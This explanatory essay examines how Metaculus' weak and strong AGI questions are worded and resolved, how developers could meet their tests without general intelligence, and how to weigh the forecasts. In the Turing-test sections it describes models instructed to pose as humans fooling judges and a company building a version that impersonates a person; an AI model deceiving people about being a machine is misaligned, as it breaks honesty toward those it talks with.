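# How AGI forecasting questions are defined, and how their resolution criteria can be gamed

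## What the AGI questions ask and how they are settled

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could match people across the whole range of reasoning and problem-solving, rather than in a single field such as chess or translation. People who want to know when it will arrive often turn to forecasting sites, where large numbers of volunteers publish probabilities for future events. The best-known AGI forecasts on such sites come from Metaculus, which has had two AGI questions open since 2020. One is about the first "weakly general" AI system and the other is about the first "general" system, and four tests settle each question. Critics object that the tests are vague, or that a developer could pass them by training a system specifically to do so or by connecting several narrow programs. The forecasts would then be for the date of something other than AGI, which would make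 them a less trustworthy guide to when AGI will arrive.

### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question is about whether or when an event will happen, or what value a quantity will take. Forecasters enter probabilities and can revise them until the question closes. Once the outcome is clear, an administrator "resolves" the question by recording the answer, and the site scores everyone against it. In an example from the Metaculus FAQ, a forecaster who holds 80% for five days on an event that then happens earns 70 points, while one who holds 20% for four of those days loses 68. On a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates. Metaculus combines the forecasts into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

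Nobody can award those points without an answer that forecasters on both sides would accept, and "Has AGI arrived?" has no such answer, because two people could watch the same system at work and disagree for years. Forecasting questions therefore need resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a question is settled. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call them the "backbone" of a question and recommend a check from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could look ahead and say definitively if the criteria had been met. She could not do this for "Will the US decline as a world power?" because she would first have to ask what counts as decline. Metaculus advises writers to break such a theme into narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP ranking.

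Replacing a vague concept with events that people can check is called operationalization. GDP rank is not the same as world power, so a forecast of GDP rank is informative about world power only to the extent that the two are correlated. The same is true of the four tests in each AGI question and AGI itself.

Only Metaculus' administrators can resolve a question, and they try to follow its written criteria closely, which the FAQ compares to a legal contract. Each question also has a background section that explains the subject, but the criteria override it wherever the two conflict. The introduction to the weak AGI question, which describes human-like general-purpose reasoning, therefore has little bearing on how the question will resolve. When no answer is possible, administrators resolve the question as "Ambiguous" if the facts are unclear, or as "Annulled" if the facts are clear but one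 of the question's assumptions has failed. Nobody receives a score in either case.

### The weak AGI question

Anthony (2020) posted Metaculus question 3479, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, on 18 January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full Metaculus text as it stood in March 2023. To qualify, a system must pass four tests that a typical college-educated person is supposed to find easy.

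One is a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. It was meant to show that a system can hold a conversation on any subject the judge picks. The test must be "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", an award from an annual chatbot contest.

Another tests common sense through Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that a reader can only interpret by knowing something about the world. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The system must get 90% right on a robust collection of these problems, such as the WinoGrande data set, or on a comparable one where people reach 90%.

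The mathematics test uses the SAT, the American college admissions exam. The system must work from images of the exam pages and reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on a full mathematics section from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The test was meant to combine mathematical reasoning with the ability to read print and diagrams. In 2023 the question's text also barred any system whose training data included ten or more SAT exams, though it allowed other mathematics problems. By 2026 the question no longer included that limit.

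The last test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player climbs through an underground maze and can go a long time without scoring a point. Programs that learn by trial and error struggled with it for years because they got so little feedback. The system must learn the game from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The test was meant to show that a system can learn and explore an unfamiliar task without much guidance.

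A developer could in principle meet these conditions with four separate programs behind one interface. The unity clause is meant to prevent this by requiring "a single unified software system", integrated enough that it can, for instance, "explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or Winograd schema question", or describe aloud how a game is going and what is on the screen. According to a bracketed note, the aim is to ensure "a single system applicable to many problems" rather than one "cobbled together" from "sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above", and not to add a test of introspection. The clause has no score, procedure or named judge, and whether it would keep out narrow systems is open to dispute.

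A public demonstration can settle the question, as can a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria, so nobody has to run all four tests in public. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. This is hard to reconcile with Metaculus' own guidelines, under which writers should never give question authors the authority to resolve questions. Metaculus does let a group of named people, called a Resolution Council, decide some of its most important questions, and the author's panel resembles one. It is less clear whether the panel or the administrators would prevail if they disagreed.

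The text also sets the answer as the day someone first publicly described the successful system and its capabilities, even if the judgement that it succeeded comes much later. A qualifying system could therefore already exist while the question is still open.

### The strong AGI question

Question 5121 followed in August 2020. It starts with a higher bar, since a test can qualify if "at least some humans" can complete it, even if most cannot. The prediction-market site Manifold has a copy with an older version of the wording, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has most of the text as of 15 March 2026.

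The Turing test here lasts two hours and is adversarial, meaning that judges are instructed to ask difficult questions, favour the human participants and unmask the machine. Participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. A machine can get through a short chat with charm and evasion, but this version was meant to show conversational ability with no weakness that a determined judge could find. The system must be able to pass "reliably", yet a single pass is enough if Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed.

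The robotics test is the only physical one in either question. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, without help, using suitable hardware and instructions written for people. One demonstration is again enough. The test was meant to show that the system can perceive and handle real objects throughout a long, fiddly job.

The question measures breadth of knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice problems by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 subjects, from law to physics. The current criterion is an average of 90% across the subjects. The older wording also required at least 75% in every subject. Without that minimum, a system could score 60% in ten subjects and still qualify if it averaged a little over 96% in the other 47.

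The programming test comes from APPS, another collection by Hendrycks and colleagues. The system must solve 90% of the problems at the level of a job interview, and only its first answer to each counts. The test was meant to show that the system can turn a description in ordinary English into a working program.

The strong AGI question's unity clause is almost identical to the weak one's, with the model car in place of the video game. The settlement rules differ only in the role of the vote by the author and two experts. They vote on the weak question only if there is a dispute, but their vote is a third way to resolve the strong question, alongside a demonstration and a developer's statement.

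The wording of both questions has changed since they opened. Hendrycks and colleagues released APPS in 2021, so Metaculus must have added that criterion after forecasting on the strong AGI question had begun. The guidelines strongly discourage changes to an open question, because people who have already forecast may be scored on terms they did not agree to. Removing the SAT limit and the 75% floor made both questions somewhat easier to satisfy. The community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the changes distort it less, but someone who compares today's median with one from 2021 is comparing answers to slightly different questions.

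### How a criterion can lose its referent

The reference to the Loebner Prize shows what can happen to a criterion that depends on an outside institution. The American businessman Hugh Loebner launched the contest in 1990. Each year the organisers gave a modest sum to the most humanlike program, and they reserved a silver medal and $25,000 for one that could pass as human in text. The later finals had four judges, four programs and four human participants. In each of four rounds, a judge exchanged instant messages with one program and one person for 25 minutes and tried to tell them apart. A program had to fool half the judges to win the silver medal, and none ever did.

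Even the winning threshold is uncertain. The International Herald Tribune (2001) also gave it as half the judges, but *Who's there?*, an account by a judge at one of the finals, put it at three out of four. If a program were so humanlike that each of the four judges could only guess, with an even chance of being wrong, it would fool at least two of them 69% of the time (11 in 16) and at least three 31% of the time (5 in 16). Under either rule, then, a flawless imitation of a person would not "reliably" pass a single contest.

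The organisers last ran the contest in this form in 2018. In 2019 they replaced it with an exhibition where members of the public chatted with programs they knew were programs, and the prize then ended. When the weak AGI question opened in January 2020, its standard for conversation already referred to a format that no longer existed. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes the general problem that the longer a question runs, the more time the world has to change in ways that make its wording unclear, as when a media outlet that was supposed to report the result closes down.

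The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal...* (2021) opened in September 2021, after the contest had ended. Five people forecast on it, with a median of July 2031, and it resolved as "Ambiguous" on 14 March 2025. "Annulled" seems the better label, since the facts were hardly in doubt and the assumption that the prize would continue was wrong, though the five forecasters would have gone unscored either way.

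The weak AGI question is better protected because it requires only a Loebner-type test, not the medal itself. Metaculus' policy also lets administrators replace a defunct source with a functional equivalent. They would then have to choose the length of the conversations, the skill of the judges and the threshold. Those choices could decide whether a given system passes, and the question gives little guidance on them. Its Loebner criterion links to Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which had drawn 791 forecasters and was closed but still unresolved in December 2024. Metaculus' approval checklist for moderators warns against such links because they spread misunderstandings from one question to the next.

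### The current predictions

Metaculus had not resolved the weak AGI question by October 2026, or the strong one by early December. For each question it publishes a median, the date by which forecasters collectively give the event a 50% chance of happening, and two quartiles, the dates for a 25% and a 75% chance. Metaculus showed both sets of figures in October 2026, but they may be older, because it had shown the same ones in July. A later reading of the strong AGI question, from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, gives only the median.

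| Question | Date read | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | October 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| Strong AGI | October 2026 | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Strong AGI | Early December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 | – |

In late October 2025, the median for the weak AGI question was 17 October 2027, and it has since moved only about six weeks earlier. The median for the strong question was June 2033, and it has moved more than three years earlier. The lower quartile date for the weak question has now passed. This doesn't discredit the forecasters, who gave only a one-in-four chance to the period before that date, and a later ruling could still put the answer in that period.

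## Passing the tests without general intelligence, and failing them with it

The claim that a developer could game these questions rests on a short argument:

1. Each question has only four tests, and anyone can read them in advance.
2. A developer can build a system for those four tests in particular.
3. The resolution criteria do not exclude such a system.
4. The question can therefore resolve although no generally intelligent system exists.

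A false positive occurs when a system without general intelligence passes the tests. Nobody disputes that the tests are few and public, and most look like things a developer could train for. The Turing test is harder to prepare for because the judge picks the subject. People mainly disagree about whether the criteria exclude a specialised system, which depends on how the developer builds it. The argument that such a system could pass, if sound, shows only that a false positive is possible. It becomes likely only if somebody chooses to build the specialised system and finishes it before a more general one passes the same tests.

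### Several programs behind one interface

The crudest approach is an ensemble, in which a router sends each task to a chatbot, a Winograd solver, an SAT program or a game player. The unity clause is meant to exclude such systems. In the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader bet 500 units of play money on "No", citing the "unified system" requirement and *Montezuma's Revenge* as reasons.

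The clause's examples alone would be easy to satisfy. If the chatbot could read the other programs' records, the ensemble could explain an SAT answer or describe its progress through a game. Even if the explanation were fluent, the panel would have to ask how the developer had assembled the system.

It is also getting harder to say what counts as a separate part. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how an OpenAI model, released in September 2026, played unfamiliar puzzle games in a setup where it could run code. Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program for navigation, then another for combat and a third for moving patrols. The result was a collection of specialised sub-systems, but Astra produced them itself after working out the rules, which looks more like general ability than a way of faking it. The unity clause doesn't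 distinguish between parts that a developer supplies and parts that the system makes for itself.

### One network tuned for every test

A developer could instead train a single neural network on all the tests. Colbourn and a commenter called fergusq argued over this in January 2026 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. *AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) had cited forecasts of a 10% chance of AGI that year in a call for a global treaty against superintelligent AI. Fergusq replied that, apart from the Turing test, the weak AGI question consisted of "simple narrow tasks", and that passing them would reveal nothing about a system's other abilities.

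Colbourn answered that one unified system had to pass all four, and that a system able to do so without special training would have to be general. But fergusq pointed out that the criteria contain nothing about special training. Colbourn then quoted the note about systems "cobbled together" from specialised parts. In reply, fergusq described fine-tuning GPT-5, then a recent OpenAI model, (training it further on chosen examples) to solve SAT mathematics and Winograd schemas and to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same weights, the numbers adjusted during training, would handle every task, so there would be no separate game-playing part. The model could still talk about its answers and its progress. It might be no better at anything else, and fergusq thought that tuning on one task would probably make it worse at dissimilar ones.

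"Ok, I take your point," Colbourn wrote, while adding that nobody seemed to be doing this even though it already looked feasible.

fergusq was right about the wording. The note's requirement of "a single system applicable to many problems" supports Colbourn's reading of the purpose, but a tuned GPT-5 would arguably meet it too. Still, the example is a weaker objection than it first appears, because GPT-5 was never a narrow system. It could already hold a conversation and explain a mathematical argument, and fergusq's list of things to train for left out the Turing test. A network with no knowledge beyond the four tests would have trouble with a judge who wanted to talk about gardening. The example therefore shows how a developer could get a broad system to meet the criteria by training it in its weak areas, and counting that system as AGI would be a smaller error than counting a collection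 of narrow skills.

The system must learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play, which gives the test some protection. Atari researchers have commonly given their programs 200 million frames per game, or about 926 hours. But the limit covers only that one game. As fergusq noted, a developer could train a system on very similar games without limit, then use the 100 hours to finish its training.

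Quotations of the weak AGI question from 2024 include a limit on SAT exams in the training data. Metaculus had probably removed it by January 2026, since fergusq complained in a footnote that models had very likely seen most of the exams, which would be an odd complaint if the limit still applied. The reason for the removal is unclear, but the limit was nearly unenforceable. Developers train on vast amounts of web text and rarely disclose what it contains, so outsiders could not count the exams, and companies were unlikely to filter them out to suit a forecasting site. Applied strictly, the limit might have disqualified every leading model. Without it, the question has no restriction on training material.

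Sometimes a system can meet a criterion without anyone tuning it. Another Metaculus question, which fergusq brought up in the same exchange, is about when an AI could comply with a request to "build me a general-purpose programming system" that can itself write a speech-transcription program "from scratch". Some commenters on that question thought this had already happened. A coding model can download standard speech recordings and write a routine training script of under 100 lines. Given enough computing power, it can also build the intermediate programming system by following a standard recipe for training a coding model. The products would be mediocre copies of existing designs. The question's background section is about AI that designs better versions of itself, but the criterion does not require any improvement.

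### Three tests, three models

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four weak AGI tests as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. These are three different OpenAI models, and the unity clause requires a single system to pass all four tests. If newer models can do everything the older ones could, this is mostly a formality, but someone still has to demonstrate it.

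The individual results are also less certain than the count implies. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, reports a best score of 89.7% on the original Winograd schemas and 77.7% on WinoGrande, the harder set that Metaculus names. Both scores are below the required 90%. GPT-4 scored comfortably above the required percentile on the SAT, but the criterion calls for giving the model only images of the exam pages, and OpenAI supplied images only for the questions that needed them.

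The Turing test evidence is better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then pick which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. With the same instructions, they picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they picked the real person.

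A Loebner final had conversations of 25 minutes. If GPT-4.5 kept up its 73% rate for that long, and four judges decided independently, it would fool at least two of them 94% of the time and at least three 70% of the time. So it could plausibly win under the looser of the two reported rules, but "reliably" would be hard to justify under the stricter one. Its rate may also fall over another 20 minutes of questions.

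A month after his count, Mollick pointed out that Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had in November 2022, just before most of the public had heard of ChatGPT. Blockchain.News also reported this. Models had improved enormously in the meantime, but forecasters may have begun to take the details of the resolution criteria more seriously.

### The Atari game and the harness

In September 2026, Joey Krug, a co-founder of the prediction market Augur, showed GPT-6 Astra playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game used in the remaining test. Krug doubted that this met the exact criteria because the model paused to reason. Notebookcheck describes a similar run through the puzzle game *Portal* by a user called CozyBlaze. The game froze while Astra reasoned, then resumed while the model carried out its next moves. The run took about 24 hours and 3,300 calls to the software that pressed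 the buttons.

Pausing may be less of a problem than Krug feared. The criterion allows the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests a limit on time within the game. Atari researchers also normally use an emulator that waits for a program's next move. Astra's training data seems a more serious problem. The game came out in 1984 and players have written many guides to it, so a model trained on web text may have memorized the route through a maze that it was supposed to discover.

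Both runs depended on a harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its memory and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which Astra wrote its own tools, shows how much a harness can matter. People can solve all of its games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two setups. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses an adapter for OpenAI's models that also preserves their hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

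The same gap appears in other results. The figures below include ARC Prize's for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026. They also include a result for Anthropic's Opus 5 from *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, for which Strands Agents used its own harness.

| Model | Standard setup | With adapter or other harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
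| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning off | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reported its top score, 99.9%, which it reached at slightly below maximum reasoning. News coverage then compared that score with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol got in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch story made this comparison without a warning. OpenAI knew how much the setup mattered, because it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) in July.

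The ARC-AGI-3 adapter provides better memory but no knowledge of the games, and a person who lost most of their train of thought after every move would do badly too. Some independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, but that is too harsh on this result. Still, a score depends on both the model and its harness, and neither Metaculus question specifies what the harness may do. A *Pokémon* forecast in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does so in a few words, allowing "no special fine-tuning and only a generic scaffold" (a scaffold is a harness). The weak AGI question does at least require the system to play from the screen, so a run of *Montezuma's Revenge* with a harness like Strands', which beat the ARC-AGI-3 games without screenshots, would not count.

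### Whether specialised systems got there first

Specialised systems led on some of the tests. Uber's Go-Explore, a program for games with few rewards, completed the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2018, although it needed far more than 100 hours of play. In 2022 Google's ST-MoE scored about 96% on WinoGrande after fine-tuning on the data set's training examples. GPT-3 had scored well below that years earlier without fine-tuning. Go-Explore and ST-MoE both relied on the kind of preparation that worries critics.

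General-purpose models led on the SAT and the Turing test. In January, fergusq suggested that a lab might build a specialised system to pass all four tests and get media attention for its supposed AGI. By October 2026 nobody had built one that resolved the weak question, even though Metaculus lists about 1,800 forecasters on it. The big labs can get attention in better ways, such as solving hard mathematics problems, and they spend their money on models they can sell for many purposes. Those models will probably pass the remaining tests as a by-product before anyone has a reason to cheat with a specialised system.

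That makes a crude false positive unlikely, but a broad model could still pass despite serious gaps. Most of the tests involve short tasks, and a model can excel at those without being able to carry out a long project reliably. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance at 76% that the market's creator will regard the system that resolves the strong question as something less than AGI, though very few traders had taken part and the answer depends on one person's judgement.

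### General systems that would fail

The criteria can also produce a false negative, where a generally intelligent system exists but the question does not resolve. This could easily happen with the Turing test. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators judged GPT-4o, the baseline model, to be human only 21% of the time. The figure was 23% for ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions. GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA, so its failure had little to do with a lack of ability.

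Judges can spot a model when it refuses a request, or when it answers an obscure question too quickly and too well. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and to say that they are machines. A company could therefore have AGI and still fail the test until someone made a version that impersonated a person. A commenter on the Manifold market *In what year will we have AGI* argued that judges should look only for human abilities the machine lacks, and that using any other clue is "cheating". Organisers could copyedit the human participants' replies and add delays to hide such clues. Another commenter doubted that anyone would run such an elaborate test.

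The strong AGI question also requires the system to assemble a model car. A system that could do every office job in the world but could not control a robot's hands would fail, however much it changed the economy. This requirement is reasonable if AGI includes physical skill. For people who mainly care about automated research or office work, it could delay the answer by years, because passing also depends on robot hardware.

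Two technology executives have made claims that, if true, would mean the forecasting questions should already have resolved. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, though Bauschard preferred to call the model "proto-AGI". Brockman hedged about whether Astra itself was the turning point but said that, for him personally, "I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

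Neither claim could resolve a Metaculus question. A developer's statement counts only if it says that a system meets the criteria, and Brockman mentioned no test. The written criteria worked as intended here, because a declaration from an interested party was not enough.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) checked Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. It found evidence of several components of general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra on some of the others. The list included ten tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied some of the best evidence for Astra, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

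The comparison also shared a problem with Mollick's count, because it drew on results from several systems. For the Turing test, the AGI Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. A more capable internal model produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, while Astra formalised and checked the proof. The AGI Society cautioned against crediting Astra with the combined results of several systems.

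## What the forecasts are worth if the criteria miss their target

A Metaculus question can resolve before AGI exists or stay open after it does, so the forecast date is only indirect evidence of when AGI will arrive. Its value depends on how often such mismatches would occur and on whether forecasters were answering the question as written.

### Two separate complaints

One complaint is that the criteria differ from AGI. Another is that forecasters may not all be predicting when the criteria will be met. Some may have studied the unity clause and the Atari rules, while others may have seen "general AI" in the title and entered a date for their own idea of AGI. The community prediction would then combine answers to different questions.

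In a report on climate change, the author wrote that Metaculus forecasters expected AI systems "better than humans at all relevant tasks" in 2042. A reader on the EA Forum asked how that followed from the question's resolution criteria. The author had assumed that this was what AGI meant, conceded that the criteria didn't state it, and asked whether to change the passage. The reader replied that it depended on how far forecasters go by the exact wording rather than the question's "vibe", but expected the wording to count for quite a lot and wanted a more careful statement. The criteria might still come close to the ordinary idea of AGI, but the forecast doesn't show that they do, so that claim needs a separate argument.

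Nobody seems to know how many forecasters read the resolution criteria. Metaculus scores forecasts only against the written criteria, which gives forecasters a reason to read them, but a weak one when the points may be years away. The share who read them matters because the community prediction is a median. Suppose 100 people forecast whether the strong AGI question will resolve by 2030. Sixty go by the criteria and enter 70%, while forty go by their own idea of AGI and enter 20%. The median is 70%. If fifteen of the sixty switch to going by their own idea of AGI and enter 20%, the median drops to 20%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

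The same confusion occurs outside Metaculus. The creator of the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* planned to rely on expert consensus instead of Metaculus' strict criteria, so the two sites' forecasts about "weak AGI" concerned different events. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a related mistake in a report on a panel of AI experts. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a rapid-progress scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The report first gave this as the probability of the scenario itself, and the institute corrected it after a critic objected.

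### Correcting a forecast for the gap

A reader who wants a probability for AGI can get one from a forecast of the question, with two more estimates:

P(AGI by t) = P(resolved by t) × P(AGI by t, given resolved) + P(unresolved by t) × P(AGI by t, given unresolved)

Here t is any date, and "resolved by t" means that the date that answers the question is t or earlier, even if the ruling comes later. Metaculus supplies the first probability, and one minus that is the probability that the question is unresolved. The reader has to supply the other two.

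Two invented cases show what the correction can do. In both, the question has a 50% chance of resolving by t.

- **A reader who worries about false positives** gives AGI a 60% chance if the question has resolved and 10% if it hasn't. The result is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.
- **A reader who worries about false negatives** trusts a pass more, at 90%, but thinks AGI could easily exist without one, at 40%, perhaps because the robotics test is holding things up. The result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

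The gap lowers the first reader's estimate by 15 points and raises the second's by 15. The direction depends on which error is more likely overall. For the first reader, a false positive has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and a false negative 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and for the second reader those figures are reversed. Someone who only lists ways to cheat on the tests has therefore left out false negatives. For the weak question, false positives are probably the more likely error. For the strong question it is harder to tell, because of the robotics test.

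The correction also depends on the year being forecast. If a false positive resolved the question in 2028, true AGI could still arrive by 2035, so the mistake would matter a lot to a forecast for 2028 but perhaps not at all to one for 2035.

Manifold's market on whether the strong question is "too weak" estimates something close to one of the missing terms. Its creator will judge whether the successful system is AGI, and may poll a couple of AI safety researchers if unsure. The rough test is whether fundamental limitations would stop the system from, say, running a company or fighting a war, or whether it only needs more computing power and other resources. At face value, the market's 76% for "too weak" leaves about a 24% chance that the system is AGI. Using 24% instead of the first reader's 60% would reduce the estimate from 35% to 17%. But only seven people had traded, with a total of 77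 units of play money, so one trader with a firm opinion could have set the probability. The market also concerns only the system that resolves the question, whereas the formula counts any AGI that exists by t.

If forecasters forecast their own idea of AGI rather than the question's criteria, the correction can introduce an error. Suppose someone enters 35% because that is their probability of AGI. A reader who applies the first set of figures gets 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 0.1, or 27.5%, even though the 35% was already a forecast of AGI.

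### Metaculus' record on AI questions

Deference means adopting a forecast as one's own belief because of who made it or how a site combined individual forecasts to produce it. The case for it rests mainly on track records. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

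A commenter on the EA Forum once quoted these average scores for the community prediction:

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Score | All questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 1,710 | 0.092 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 777 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 334 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 57 | 0.133 |

On AI questions forecast a year ahead, the community did slightly worse than if it had always answered 50%. Thirteen questions are too few to show that it had no skill, and the single question at three years is not enough to conclude anything. A second Metaculus aggregate, which gave more weight to forecasters with good records, scored 0.107 on the same thirteen questions.

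In 2023, Metaculus answered a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance" with a larger analysis. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction scored 0.207, about the same as someone who always says 71% and is right 71% of the time (0.206). The forecasts were only modestly informative, but some of the questions may have been close to coin flips. Even in a simulation that assumed perfectly calibrated forecasts (events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time), the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of runs.

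The community did better on 88 questions about a quantity or date. Metaculus scored these with a measure that averages the Brier score over every possible threshold, and the community got 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the range. Luck would almost never produce a difference that large. Metaculus staff did the analysis, which a commenter pointed out was a conflict of interest, but the result is good evidence that the forecasts contained real information about AI.

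The forecasters' track record is weaker evidence about AGI dates. A question enters the record only after it resolves, which favours questions that settle quickly. The questions in this analysis ranged from export bans to company strategy, and Metaculus conceded that a good overall record doesn't guarantee accuracy on any specific AI question. The record also measures only how well forecasters predict what the criteria describe. Even perfect forecasts of resolution would provide only one of the three estimates in the formula.

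Skill on short-range questions also doesn't always show whose long-range forecasts are right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a tournament on existential risks in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records on world events, debated domain experts for months. The two groups still disagreed substantially about AI at the end, so at least one of them must have been far off.

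Giving Metaculus' AGI forecasts partial weight fits the record better than deferring to them fully or ignoring them. The research group Epoch AI gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23 among the judgement-based forecasts in its review of AI timelines. One EA Forum commenter went too far in concluding that Metaculus' AGI forecasts are no more informative than a coin flip. Another replied that they probably beat chance at telling whether AGI is ten or twenty years away.

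### Missed forecasts on clear criteria

Better criteria would not have prevented some of the worst recent misses. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. In September, OpenAI published its solution to one of these seven famous mathematics problems, Navier–Stokes. The forecasters knew what they were predicting, since hardly anyone would confuse such a solution with something else.

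An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single miss could be bad luck. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists many misses in the same direction. The first two forecasts below are Todd's own, and they were higher than most people's.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
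| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

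Even forecasters who had recently studied the trend underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. An estimate soon put the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on this measure, up from five for the previous leader, though the estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January forecast much too conservative.

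Some forecasts instead overestimated the pace of AI progress, including *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to roughly 75%.

Todd notes that most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. An earlier Metaculus tournament had a similar split. On the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and of research publications. If people systematically underestimate benchmark progress, the AGI questions could resolve earlier than the medians suggest, because they consist largely of benchmarks. But when scores rise much faster than economic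 effects, a pass is also weaker evidence of general ability. These two errors partly cancel out for someone using the median to estimate when AGI will arrive.

### How much the definition explains

Defenders of the forecasts can reply that dates have moved earlier under almost every definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues find this in expert surveys, on forecasting platforms and in models based on computing power. They report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A badly worded question could explain why one forecast is early, but not why forecasts based on other definitions also moved earlier.

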